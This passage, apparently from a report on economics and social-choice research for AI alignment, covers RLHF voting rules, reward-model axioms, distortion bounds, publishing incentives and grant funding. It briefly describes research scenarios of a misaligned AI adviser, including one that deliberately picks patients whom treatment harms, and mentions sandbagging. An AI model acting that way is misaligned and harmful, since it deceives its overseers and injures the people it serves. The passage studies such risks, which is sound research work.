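B ranks first only because everyone prefers it to C, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, A would win. A would also win if the developer added three paraphrases of B to the pool. Each version of B would win only half of its contests against the others, which would lower B's average win rate from 70% to 58%, while A's would stay at 60%.

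Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, so that adding another paraphrase hardly changes the scores. The developer must still choose how to measure similarity.

B may be a reasonable answer, and treating any departure from the majority as a defect, as some of this literature does, seems hasty. No annotator ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last. Borda favours answers that nearly everyone can accept, though its critics reply that such answers tend to be bland. For a question about abortion, a developer might well want the answer that fewer people hate.

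### When everyone agrees and the score does not

Ranking an answer below one that every annotator considers worse is much harder to defend. The Borda count never does this, but real reward models can, because they have to score answers that no annotator has seen and so calculate scores from an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of features and training sets the weights.

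Ge and colleagues proved that the usual training objectives, including Bradley-Terry, fail two requirements for some sets of answers and annotators. The first, Pareto optimality, is that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must rank higher. The second, pairwise majority consistency, is that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, training must produce it.

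An invented example shows how this can happen. Four answers differ in their number of jokes and in accuracy:

| Answer | Jokes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 1 |
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

All annotators give a point for each unit of accuracy. Sixty percent of them also add a point per joke, and the other 40% subtract one. The first group ranks the answers W, X, Y, Z and the second ranks them Y, Z, X, W, so everybody prefers Y to Z. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons on each pair gives a weight of about +0.15 for jokes and −0.40 for accuracy. The resulting reward model ranks Z above Y and penalises accuracy, which all the annotators wanted.

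The problem comes from W and X. The majority for W over X is as large as that for X over Z, so the fit needs gaps of similar size, but W has only one more joke than X, while X has five more than Z. A weight on jokes large enough to produce the first gap makes the second far too wide, and training compensates with a negative weight on accuracy. The unanimous comparison has little effect on the fit because Y and Z differ so little. The fit reverses them by only 0.004 points, but the same weights would lower the scores of accurate answers that no annotator had objected to.

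Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any weighted-sum rule of this kind that depends only on majority preferences must sometimes override a unanimous preference. They designed another rule that meets both requirements. It takes the answers that some weights can put first without overriding a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that beats the most other answers by majority. It fills each later place in the same way.

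*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) follows up the work of Ge and colleagues. Halpern and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with showing that unanimity can also fail in richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training on both synthetic and real preference data. This second paper is more practical for a developer, although its reward model is still linear.

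### Welfare lost, and a game instead of a score

Axioms can show that a method goes wrong but not how much anyone loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss. In its model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the user's valuation and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, a user picks the answer they value more 99% of the time if the two values are 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

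Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons show little about how strongly users prefer one answer to another. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The strong preferences of the 20% almost exactly offset the mild preferences of the 80%, so A wins about half of its comparisons, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of any other answer is 0.08. If there are hundreds of answers and every comparison seems equally likely to go either way, no method can identify A.

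Gölz and colleagues proved that, when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. For RLHF the guarantee is worse. Its distortion can be as high as roughly β when β is large, and never exceeds the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at β = 5.

That ceiling disappears once developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they normally do. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a case where one answer dominates the comparisons, but the restricted model can hardly ever give it. Training fits the scores to comparisons with that answer, so the scores are inaccurate for the two answers the model actually has to choose between. The model may then pick an answer that a tiny minority loves over one that a large majority mildly likes.

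Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using a score. Two versions of a model answer the same question, and each version's payoff depends on how often people prefer its answer. Training looks for the equilibrium of this game, a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. The method's distortion equals the lower bound, with or without the restriction.

In the 60–40 example, Nash learning always gives A because it beats both other answers. In the first section's election with 23 voters, the majorities run in a circle, so the equilibrium is a lottery: B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. C, the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability. Without a circle, one answer beats every other and no lottery is needed. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu et al., 2025) studies such circles and when a reward model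 can represent people's preferences.

The worst cases are a strong argument for Nash learning only if something like them occurs in practice, and these proofs cannot show how often it does. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, but for open-ended text, developers can only approach it by having the model play against versions of itself. It may be easier to ask annotators better questions. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can under mild conditions reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then pursue any notion of welfare it chose.

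The results also apply to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asked users to choose between two anonymous models' replies and fitted the same Bradley-Terry model to their votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### What the Berkeley workshop added

Much of this research began elsewhere. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied impossibility theorems by Arrow and Amartya Sen to RLHF in October, two months before the workshop. Sen's theorem shows that a rule which accepts all preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person a private sphere of choice. The mathematics behind the Borda result is far older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo.

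| Work | Date | Link to the Berkeley workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility theorems applied to RLHF | October 2023 | Earlier |
| Borda result restated for RLHF, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell | December 2023 | No author attended |
| Nash learning, by Munos and colleagues | 2023 | Separate; its equilibrium is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries |
| Ge and colleagues | September 2023 to May 2024 | Begun earlier; no author attended |
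| Conitzer and colleagues | April 2024 | Grew out of the workshop |
| Gölz and colleagues | May 2025 | Two of the three authors attended |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | 2026 | On the programme of a successor workshop |

The distortion paper is the best candidate for a technical result that the workshop encouraged, but even that link is weak because Gölz had already co-written a paper on language models and social choice by September 2023.

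Similar papers also appeared around the same time as the position paper. Ge and colleagues counted three such papers among a surge of related work in early 2024. One was Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), which is more cautious about how far results on voting carry over. Somebody would probably have made the general argument without the Berkeley workshop. The workshop more plausibly contributed a joint statement by voting theorists and people who train models, and a series of further meetings. The organisers' page lists workshops in October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. Hollender and Kraiczy's paper appears in the last workshop's *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26*.

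Other researchers did take notice. In a thread that began with *SC4AI'25*, a call for papers by Conitzer, Heitzig and colleagues (2025), Heitzig wrote that the position paper ranked third among 2024's social choice papers on the search engine Semantic Scholar, though he did not specify the measure. New theory papers kept appearing through 2026, including *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which extends the distortion results to groups of users. Some of this uptake surely came from people the workshop's funders never paid, but it is mostly computer scientists citing other computer scientists.

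### Does the rule matter, and does anyone use it?

A developer could reply that all this matters only where people disagree, and the 60–40 example supports that. If a share p of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A scores higher when p exceeds two thirds. Borda and majority rule therefore give different winners only when A's majority is between 50% and 67%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The voting rule hardly matters for a request to fix a spreadsheet bug, but it matters more for questions about religion, politics, or how much risk a model should take on a user's behalf.

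Another reply concerns how developers collect data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The proof is less reassuring about the outcome than about the algorithm, because a single evaluator may not represent anyone else. In the 60–40 case, that evaluator has a 40% chance of ranking B above A.

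There is little evidence that developers have adopted any of this. The best lead is a second-hand report. In *Anca Dragan podcast mentioning SC4AI*, Heitzig (2024) told the workshop's mailing list that Dragan, who had attended the Berkeley meeting, had talked on a podcast about using social choice methods, simulated diverse preferences and deliberation to align Google's Gemini models. This doesn't establish whether Google trained a released model that way or whether the workshop had any influence.

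Developers had also begun to try public input on their own. Conitzer and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 work on training a model with principles from the public and an OpenAI grant programme for democratic input. Those projects may have influenced the workshop more than the reverse.

As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still described some links between social choice and alignment, including Nash learning and maximal lotteries, as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Researchers have moved into industry faster than these methods have become established. Daniel Halpern, for example, was at Harvard when he co-wrote the 2024 paper on axioms, and the 2026 survey lists him at Google Research.

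## Publishing, credit and careers across the two fields

Work on voting and RLHF grew quickly partly because computer scientists get promoted for it. An economist might gain much less from proving the same theorem, and would wait far longer to learn whether it helped. The economists who called alignment a career risk were responding to real rules about which work counts toward promotion.

### What each field counts

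Economics departments judge young researchers mainly on a few long papers and give special weight to five journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (2020), James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan studied the careers of economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010. Economists with three articles in the five journals received tenure at a rate about 370% higher than colleagues who had published a similar amount elsewhere. Some of the gap surely reflects better papers, but young economists still have to plan around it.

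Getting into those journals takes years. Glenn Ellison found in 2002 that the leading ones took roughly two years to accept a paper, up from six to nine months around 1970, mainly because editors had started asking for extensive revisions. His figure is old, but two years is still a sensible planning assumption. The papers are also long. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) takes more than 80 pages to set out a theory of how to control AI agents over time.

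Computer scientists earn most of their credit at conferences. The Web Conference's *Call for Research Tracks* gives a deadline of 7 October 2025 and a decision date of 13 January 2026, 98 days later. NeurIPS took about four months to reach decisions in 2025. Authors can send a rejected paper to another conference soon afterwards. A productive researcher publishes several papers a year.

AI safety researchers often post their work on a forum or on the preprint server arXiv, where readers can respond the same day. Readers' comments led Carlier and Davidson to weaken their claim about rents, but a tenure committee is unlikely to count this kind of peer review. Some safety work also goes through conferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the proceedings of an AI safety conference on 15 July 2026.

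Author order also means different things in the two fields. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, as do most theoretical computer scientists. Machine-learning researchers usually put the main contributor first and often the senior one last. Suppose Zhou, an economist, proves a theorem about sandbagging, and Adams, a machine-learning student, spends a month testing it on real models. An economics journal would print "Adams and Zhou", and a machine-learning hiring committee might take Adams for the lead author. Printing "Zhou and Adams" would suggest to economists that Adams had done very little. A footnote explaining who did what would prevent most of this confusion, and the two should agree on it before they start.

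*Exploring the Shape of Economics* (2025) reviews citation studies and describes economics and management as among the least interdisciplinary fields in the social sciences and humanities. The leading economics journals have done little to bring in outside ideas, unlike those in other large social sciences. An economist who cites mostly machine-learning papers is therefore asking these journals to accept outside ideas, which they rarely do.

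### A joint venue since 1999

Of the remedies tried, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) has run the longest. SIGecom, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, has organized it since 1999. *SoK* (2025), a paper about a conference on computer science and law, ranks EC among the most successful interdisciplinary conferences in computing. It also names two smaller meetings on similar subjects, the Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory and the Conference on Web and Internet Economics, and two on fairness and responsible computing.

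EC's organisers had to solve a problem that any joint venue for alignment would also face. Computer scientists want a full paper in the proceedings, because that is what their departments count. But some economics journals refuse results that have already appeared in proceedings, so a full paper there could prevent an economist from publishing the journal article she needs for tenure. Under SIGecom's *Call for Papers* for 2026, every submission goes through the same review, and after acceptance the authors choose whether to print the whole paper or a one-page abstract with a link to it. Authors who choose the abstract can still publish in a journal, and they avoid the fee that some authors now have to pay for a full paper.

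The organisers have since removed other obstacles. Since 2025, according to SIGecom's *Call for Contributions* for that year, authors have been able to submit a paper that is already under review at a journal, provided the journal has neither accepted it nor asked for a revision. They can also ask EC to forward its reviews to a journal, which SIGecom expects to speed up the decision. Four of the top five economics journals now take part, the exception being the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The *American Economic Review*, the best-known journal in economics, joined only in 2026, 27 years after the conference began, even though economists had helped to run it.

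The two fields found it harder to share reviewing than to share a programme. A reviewer trained in economics may ask whether a model explains anything, while one trained in computer science may ask how fast the algorithm runs. EC's chairs divided submissions into three tracks in 2012. In *Notes from the EC'13 Program Chairs*, McAfee and Tardos report expanding the artificial intelligence track to include applied game theory. By 2025 EC had four tracks, each for a different method.

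In 2026 the organisers stopped asking authors to choose a track. Authors instead named other venues where they might send the paper, and reviewers named the venues where they regularly publish and review. An algorithm used these answers, along with topics and workloads, to match papers with reviewers. An economist's paper on persuasion should therefore reach reviewers who know the standards of economics journals. A funder planning a joint workshop could easily use the same method to assign proposals to reviewers.

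The conference also came to look like an economics meeting only gradually. It was called Electronic Commerce until the group renamed it, as Parkes (2013) reported to members. The first meeting under the new name, at Stanford in June 2014, coincided with one held by the National Bureau of Economic Research's market design group. The conference's programme chairs that year, Conitzer and the economist David Easley, came from both fields.

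It is unclear what share of EC's authors work in economics departments. The lists of papers mostly give only authors' universities, and someone listed under "Stanford University" could work in economics, computer science or the business school. Without that figure, we can't tell how much EC has drawn in economists and how much it has given computer scientists a place to do economics. SIGecom could find out by asking authors for their department when they submit.

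### Auctions, kidneys and online markets

EC's record is strongest where someone needed a rule and had data to test it on. *Failure-aware kidney exchange*, in the *Proceedings of the 14th ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce*, is about patients who swap donors because their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Many planned swaps fall through before surgery. Suppose each match has a 50% chance of holding and a swap goes ahead only if all its matches hold. A three-way swap then includes more planned transplants than a two-way swap but yields fewer on average, 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 compared with 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

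SIGecom's *Accepted Papers* for 2014 include one on an auction for reallocating radio spectrum. The American government ran an auction of that type in 2016 and 2017, buying frequencies from broadcasters and selling them to mobile companies for nearly $20 billion. Online markets have also become a regular subject, and papers on them often have authors from Google or Microsoft. In 2026, three employees of New York City's public schools co-wrote a paper on how the city assigns pupils to high schools.

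EC was about 15 years old when the spectrum and kidney papers appeared. It probably deserves only part of the credit, because economists were already advising governments on auctions and would have continued without it. More plausibly, the conference gave computer scientists and economists a place to learn each other's standards and a publication to list on their CVs for doing so. That timescale is still discouraging for a funder offering a three-year grant. Auction designers also had customers who knew what they wanted to buy or sell, whereas alignment theorists have found few developers who will use their results.

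### How much alignment work the joint venues accept

A count of titles gives a rough measure. It will miss papers with uninformative titles, and the boundary of the subject is debatable.

| Meeting | Papers | Clearly on alignment or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| EC 2024 | about 204 | 0 |
| EC 2025 | 206 | 1 |
| TARK 2025 | 33 | 0 |
| EC 2026 | 290 | 3 |

SIGecom's *EC 2024 Accepted Papers* lists a few papers on topics close to AI safety, such as one on contracts with safety inspections and one on how tennis umpires behave when a machine checks their calls. The only paper in *EC 2025 Accepted Papers* that is clearly about AI safety is a laboratory experiment on how people misjudge the alignment of generative AI.

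The conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), normally held every other year, attracts logicians, philosophers, computer scientists and economists. Under TARK's 2025 *Call for Papers*, economists can make the same choice to print only a short abstract, and two of that year's four invited speakers were economists. The closest match in TARK's *Accepted Papers* is by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, on choosing which game to play so that every party does at least as well. Another paper covers mechanism design when people are unaware of some possibilities, which resembles the UK AI Security Institute's problem of unforeseen capabilities. TARK seems well suited to the Institute's questions about bounded rationality and agents that read each other's code, but in 2025 hardly anyone submitted such work, or the reviewers rejected it.

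SIGecom's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers* lists *Contracting for Unobservable AI Safety*, by Shanfeng Hu, and *Robust Trust*, by the economic theorists Piotr Dworczak and Alex Smolin. Dworczak and Smolin study when an AI adviser is useful even though it might be misaligned, according to *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* A third paper is by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern.

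In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who lets an AI system decide which patients to treat without knowing whether the system shares her aims. As an invented example, suppose treatment would help 70 of 100 patients and harm the other 30 by an equal amount, and only the AI can tell them apart. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 40. If the designer lets the AI pick 70 patients, an aligned system picks the 70 whom treatment helps, and the benefit rises to 70. A misaligned system picks the 30 whom treatment harms and 40 others, so the benefit drops to 10. Compared with treating everyone, she gains or loses 30. If she lets it pick 90 patients, the benefit is 50 or 30, so she gains or loses 10.

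In the April 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang proved that this one-for-one exchange holds as long as nothing limits how well the AI can predict the results of treatment. The designer can do better by limiting the information the AI receives. By June, they had shown that the best limits are asymmetric. For example, the designer might supply data that reveal who is very likely to benefit but not who is very likely to suffer. An aligned system can still find good candidates for treatment, while a misaligned one has trouble finding people to harm.

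Three papers out of 290 is about 1%. The rise from zero in two years is encouraging, but it's too small to call a trend, and EC grew by 40% between 2025 and 2026. The British government's grants for established economists contributed little to the rise, because papers for EC 2026 were due on 9 February, eleven days before the government announced the Alignment Project's first awards. The 2027 programme is the first EC programme that could show an effect of the awards.

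EC's review process is also poorly suited to alignment papers. Authors in 2026 chose from 25 topics, including contract design, information design and the economic aspects of large language models, but none on alignment or safety. The reviewers of an alignment paper are therefore likely to be experts on its method rather than on safety. They can check the theorem and compare it with earlier theory, but may not notice that the model's assumptions remove the hardest part of the problem. Adding a safety topic and recruiting a few safety researchers as reviewers would take SIGecom very little effort.

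### One paper, several routes

A hypothetical assistant professor of economics starts her job in 2023. She finishes an alignment paper on 17 September 2025, the date of Fudenberg and Liang's first version. Her department will send her work to outside referees on 1 July 2028. In this example, a top-five journal takes six months to reject a paper and two years to accept one.

| Route | Sent | Decision | What her department sees in July 2028 |
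|---|---|---|---|
| Forum or preprint server | 17 Sep 2025 | None needed | A working paper |
| The Web Conference | 7 Oct 2025 | 13 Jan 2026 | A publication that economists may discount |
| EC, abstract only | 9 Feb 2026 | 18 May 2026 | A good sign, but no journal article |
| First journal accepts | 17 Sep 2025 | Sep 2027 | A top-five article |
| Second journal accepts | Mar 2026 | Mar 2028 | A top-five article |
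| Third journal accepts | Sep 2026 | Sep 2028 | An article still under review |

A preprint is by far the fastest way to reach AI developers, and it need not rule out later publication, because EC and most economics journals accept work that is already online. A computer science conference is the quickest route to refereed publication, but it is riskier because some economics journals, where publication is most valuable, will not consider results if the conference has printed the full paper.

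EC fits around the journals much better. On 9 February 2026 the first journal still has her paper, but EC's rules now let her submit it anyway. If the journal's editor had already asked for a revision, she could not submit, though she could be nominated for a session on work published elsewhere. An author hears by 26 March whether the paper has reached the second round, answers reviewers' questions between 21 and 25 April, and presents in Rome in July. If she takes the abstract option, she can't later send the paper to NeurIPS or any other conference with published proceedings.

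The table also shows that only two journals can consider the paper early enough to accept it before July 2028. Suppose each top-five journal has a 10% chance of accepting an ordinary theory paper of this quality, but only a 5% chance of accepting an alignment paper, because referees find the subject strange. With two attempts, her chance of a top-five article is 1 − 0.9² = 19% for the ordinary paper and 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% for the alignment paper. These probabilities are invented, but a young economist who suspects the real ones are similar has good reason to write the ordinary paper.

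The forwarded reviews could help her if they shortened the third journal's decision by three months. Its acceptance would then arrive just in time, and the alignment paper's chance would rise from 10% to 14%. That is a modest gain for a conference trip, and she would get it only if the third journal she tries is one that takes EC's reviews.

After tenure, the same author could try all five journals, finishing in September 2029. Her chances would be 41% for the ordinary paper and 23% for the one on alignment. The unfashionable subject lowers her chances by more percentage points than it did before, but her job no longer depends on the outcome. She could also spend a year learning how developers train models, or publish at a machine-learning conference instead of in a journal. The problem hardly arises for a junior algorithmic game theorist, because an EC paper is the publication that counts,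 and EC would decide on it in May 2026.

Slow journals harm careers more than they harm the spread of ideas. *Friend or Foe* was public for almost ten months before EC met, and by then the guide for economists had taken several open questions from it, including how a designer should treat an AI system she deals with repeatedly. But preprints change, so readers who use a result need to know which version it comes from. The September 2025 abstract of *Friend or Foe* is about which patient attributes to reveal, while the June 2026 abstract adds limits on how many patients the AI may treat.

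### Has fashion removed the risk?

This picture may already be partly out of date, because economists now want to work on AI. Tian, in Texas A&M's economics department, describes a growing economics literature on delegation, alignment and control, and lists Fudenberg and Liang, Dworczak and Smolin, and several others. Within a month of Bergemann, Koh and Morris's paper, Tian had a first draft extending their approach to changing relationships. Theorists don't usually work that quickly on a subject they think will hurt their careers. The National Bureau of Economic Research has also held workshops on transformative AI.

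Economists can now publish work on catastrophe too. The guide for economists, which warned that models ending in disaster may be hard to place, also points readers to a 2024 paper by Charles Jones on when to stop developing AI. Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of human extinction, and the paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a respectable journal outside the top five. He framed extinction as one side of a trade-off, which is how economists like to frame problems, and he was a tenured professor at Stanford.

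Most of the prominent researchers on Tian's list are similarly secure. Fudenberg, Bergemann and Morris had made their reputations long before they wrote about alignment, so their interest is little evidence of how a department would treat a beginner. It may help beginners indirectly, since senior theorists referee papers and write tenure letters.

The excitement about AI is also mostly about questions other than safety. Nineteen papers in EC's 2026 programme mention AI or language models in their titles, but only two are clearly about alignment or safety. The rest cover subjects such as productivity, advertising, copyright and the pricing of chatbots' computing time. A young economist who wants to benefit from the excitement can choose one of these subjects and stay close to what journals already publish, so the excitement may even draw people away from safety.

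Andrew Koh's publications suggest a compromise, which is to work on AI safety alongside other topics in economics. Koh has written with Bergemann and Morris, and with Gillian Hadfield on economies of AI agents. Koh is also an author of four papers in EC's 2026 programme, on persuasion, demand, prices and the regulation of technology. A theorist with this range does not depend on one editor's opinion of alignment. The drawbacks are that safety gets only part of the researcher's time, and that readers may give most of the credit for a joint paper to its famous authors, since alphabetical order does not show who did the work.

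Better evidence will take a while, because a paper that first appeared in September 2025 would, at the usual pace, reach a top-five journal in late 2027 at the earliest, and tenure committees would weigh it after that. Until some junior economists have won tenure largely on alignment papers, a programme that recruits assistant professors is asking them to risk their jobs on the profession coming to value this work. The programme should tell them so, and it could reduce the risk by choosing problems whose answers would interest theorists even without the connection to AI.

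## Funding through a dedicated foundation: the Cooperative AI Foundation

A paper on alignment can take a researcher a year or more, so it needs more funding than a workshop lasting a few days. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, launched the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The final figure was $6.5 million, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

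### The 2015 grants

One of the 37 projects was clearly in economics. Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to work out how taxes should change as machines take over more work. Supporting people who lose their jobs requires higher taxes, but higher taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. The Future of Life Institute recommended $76,318 for him and $200,000 each for David Parkes, Michael Wellman and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists who use game theory.

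Parkes, then at Harvard, asked how to reward each AI system in a group so that the whole group behaves well. For example, a self-driving car may have one system that steers and another that brakes, and the two have to work together to turn left safely. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher David Parkes* that after about a year, the grant's two publications were both about privacy in machine learning. In later work closer to safety, Parkes and three colleagues simulated a driver who shares control of a car with an AI system, overestimates the danger of the fast lanes, and can override the system but incurs a penalty for doing so. A system that planned around the driver's mistake did considerably better than one that assumed the driver judged the road correctly. When the penalty was small, the system that assumed correct judgment did worse than one that adopted the driver's mistaken beliefs,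 because the driver kept overriding it. Parkes had published on steering a learner through its rewards as early as 2008, so he might have done something similar without the grant.

Wellman, at Michigan, studied what AI traders could do to financial markets. One danger is spoofing. A trader who wants to sell shares places large orders to buy, waits for others to see the apparent demand and push the price up, sells, and cancels the orders. Wellman's team reproduced this in simulated markets to learn when it works and how to detect it (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*). The grant also supported a collaboration with Uday Rajan, a professor of finance. *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (Wellman and Rajan, 2017) credits the project, and the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) interviewed both about market manipulation and the control of AI.

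Wellman kept working on the subject. He told a Senate committee about the risks in 2023 (University of Michigan, *Senate testimony*, 2023). *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2025) warns that new systems could worsen manipulation and open loopholes in regulation. But he had been working on automated trading since about 2000, and the Senate might well have invited him anyway.

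Conitzer, then at Duke, wanted to teach AI systems to make moral judgements. In early tests, his team predicted people's ratings of how wrong an action was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and was right 55% of the time. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, compares this with 20% for random guessing. Always guessing the most common rating would be a fairer comparison, and would be right more than 20% of the time unless people used all five ratings equally often.

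The project also led to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). The researchers asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, turned the answers into weights, and used these to choose between otherwise equally good sets of transplants. In simulations, the weights' exact values mattered much less than the order in which they ranked patients. The first author, Rachel Freedman, later worked with Conitzer on the position paper about social choice and alignment. She may be the grant's best result, although she was a student when the kidney research began, not an established researcher who had been recruited.

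Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that, of the roughly eight projects that had been below the funding line, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected. According to the update, the Future of Life Institute also made an avoidable mistake by funding multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and to get their universities to approve new posts.

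### Lasting interest or a small pool?

Parkes, Wellman and Conitzer all later received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperative AI. Besides the grant for Conitzer's lab, it began funding Parkes and Matthias Gerstgrasser in 2024 with $140,000, and Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty with $347,424.

Conitzer provides the strongest evidence of lasting interest. In 2016 his team was not concerned with AI systems that might wipe out humanity, which he thought would not be a threat for a long time. He has since told the Future of Life Institute that his lab's research is relevant to "AI existential safety", which means preventing such a disaster. The grant may have contributed to this change, but ten years of progress in AI may have too.

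The pool also looks small. These three were the 2015 grantees whose proposals relied most clearly on game theory, and the Foundation funded all of them. All three also contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Foundation's best-known report. They had tenure and worked in computer science, so they risked little by taking up the subject. A new funder can easily count such people as its own recruits when another funder reached them years before. The Foundation is more likely to have made a difference to the more junior partners, Gerstgrasser and Chakraborty.

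### Where the money went

Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, backed the launch of the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million, according to the charity's 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*. The Foundation offered £90,000 to £140,000 and wanted a chief executive who would find a wider range of donors. It chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

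The Foundation awarded £657,000 (about $840,000) in new grants in 2024. At that rate, grants alone would take almost 18 years to use up the $15 million commitment, which also has to cover staff, contests and events. The slow pace may mean that the Foundation had more money than good proposals, or only that a small staff was being careful.

The Foundation says it judges grant proposals by whether the research will improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. Its grant lists give each project's recipients, amount and aim, but not the number of applicants or the reasons for selection, so outsiders cannot follow the applicants who narrowly missed out. The Foundation revised its grant programme at the end of 2024 and added a track for early-career researchers.

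By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of 17 grants, worth about $3.7 million at rough exchange rates. It described 12 of them in December 2024 and the other five the following July, with four more from 2025 still to come. The table sorts the 17 by the recipients' main posts. Some recipients have more than one, so another reader might move a grant or two between the lower rows.

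| Recipients' main posts | Grants | Approximate value | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments | 0 | $0 | None |
| Computer science, using game theory | 5 | $1.34 million | Conitzer; Joseph Halpern; Gerstgrasser and Parkes; Procaccia; Chakraborty and Wellman |
| Other computer science and engineering | 6 | $1.18 million | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt; Hadfield-Menell; Khan; Jaques and Levine; Vinitsky; Doshi-Velez |
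| Psychology, business, sustainability, peace research | 4 | $1.04 million | Gerstenberg and Sadigh (a computer scientist); Kleiman-Weiner; Barfuss; Hatz |
| Organisations outside universities | 2 | $0.13 million | Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute |

None of the 17 grants went to an economics department, and five went to computer scientists who use game theory. Conitzer comes closest to an exception, since one of his titles at Duke was professor of economics. The Foundation never set out to recruit economists, so it didn't fail by its own standards. But the work it funded included bargaining, commitment and shared resources, which economists have studied for decades. Anyone who wants economists will probably have to recruit them directly, because advertising a subject they know well isn't enough.

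### What some of the grants found

Ariel Procaccia's grant of $233,264 was for research on how one AI system should act for several people who want different things. Suppose a household robot spends a fraction x of its time cleaning and the rest cooking. Ann values this at 10x and Ben values it at 1 − x. A robot that maximised the sum, 1 + 9x, would spend all its time cleaning, just because Ann uses bigger numbers. Nash welfare, one of the project's methods, multiplies the values instead. The product, 10x(1 − x), is largest when x is 1/2, and multiplying Ann's numbers by a thousand wouldn't change that. If a third person shared Ann's tastes, the robot would spend two thirds of its time cleaning.

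The project's other method is voting, which is difficult here because the robot can divide its time in infinitely many ways and nobody can rank them all. In 2024 Procaccia and two co-authors solved this by scoring each behaviour by the share of possible behaviours a person likes less. Ann prefers spending 70% of the time cleaning to 70% of the alternatives, while Ben prefers it to 30% of them. These shares work like Borda points and make several familiar voting rules usable. Using the method still requires knowing what each person wants, which the project proposed to learn by watching how people behave.

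Max Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington's business school, received $293,574 to study how norms of cooperation arise among self-interested AI agents. One of his test environments, GovSim, has language models share a resource. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit. They can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they each take 15, the remaining 25 grow only to 50, which is too little for another catch of 75.

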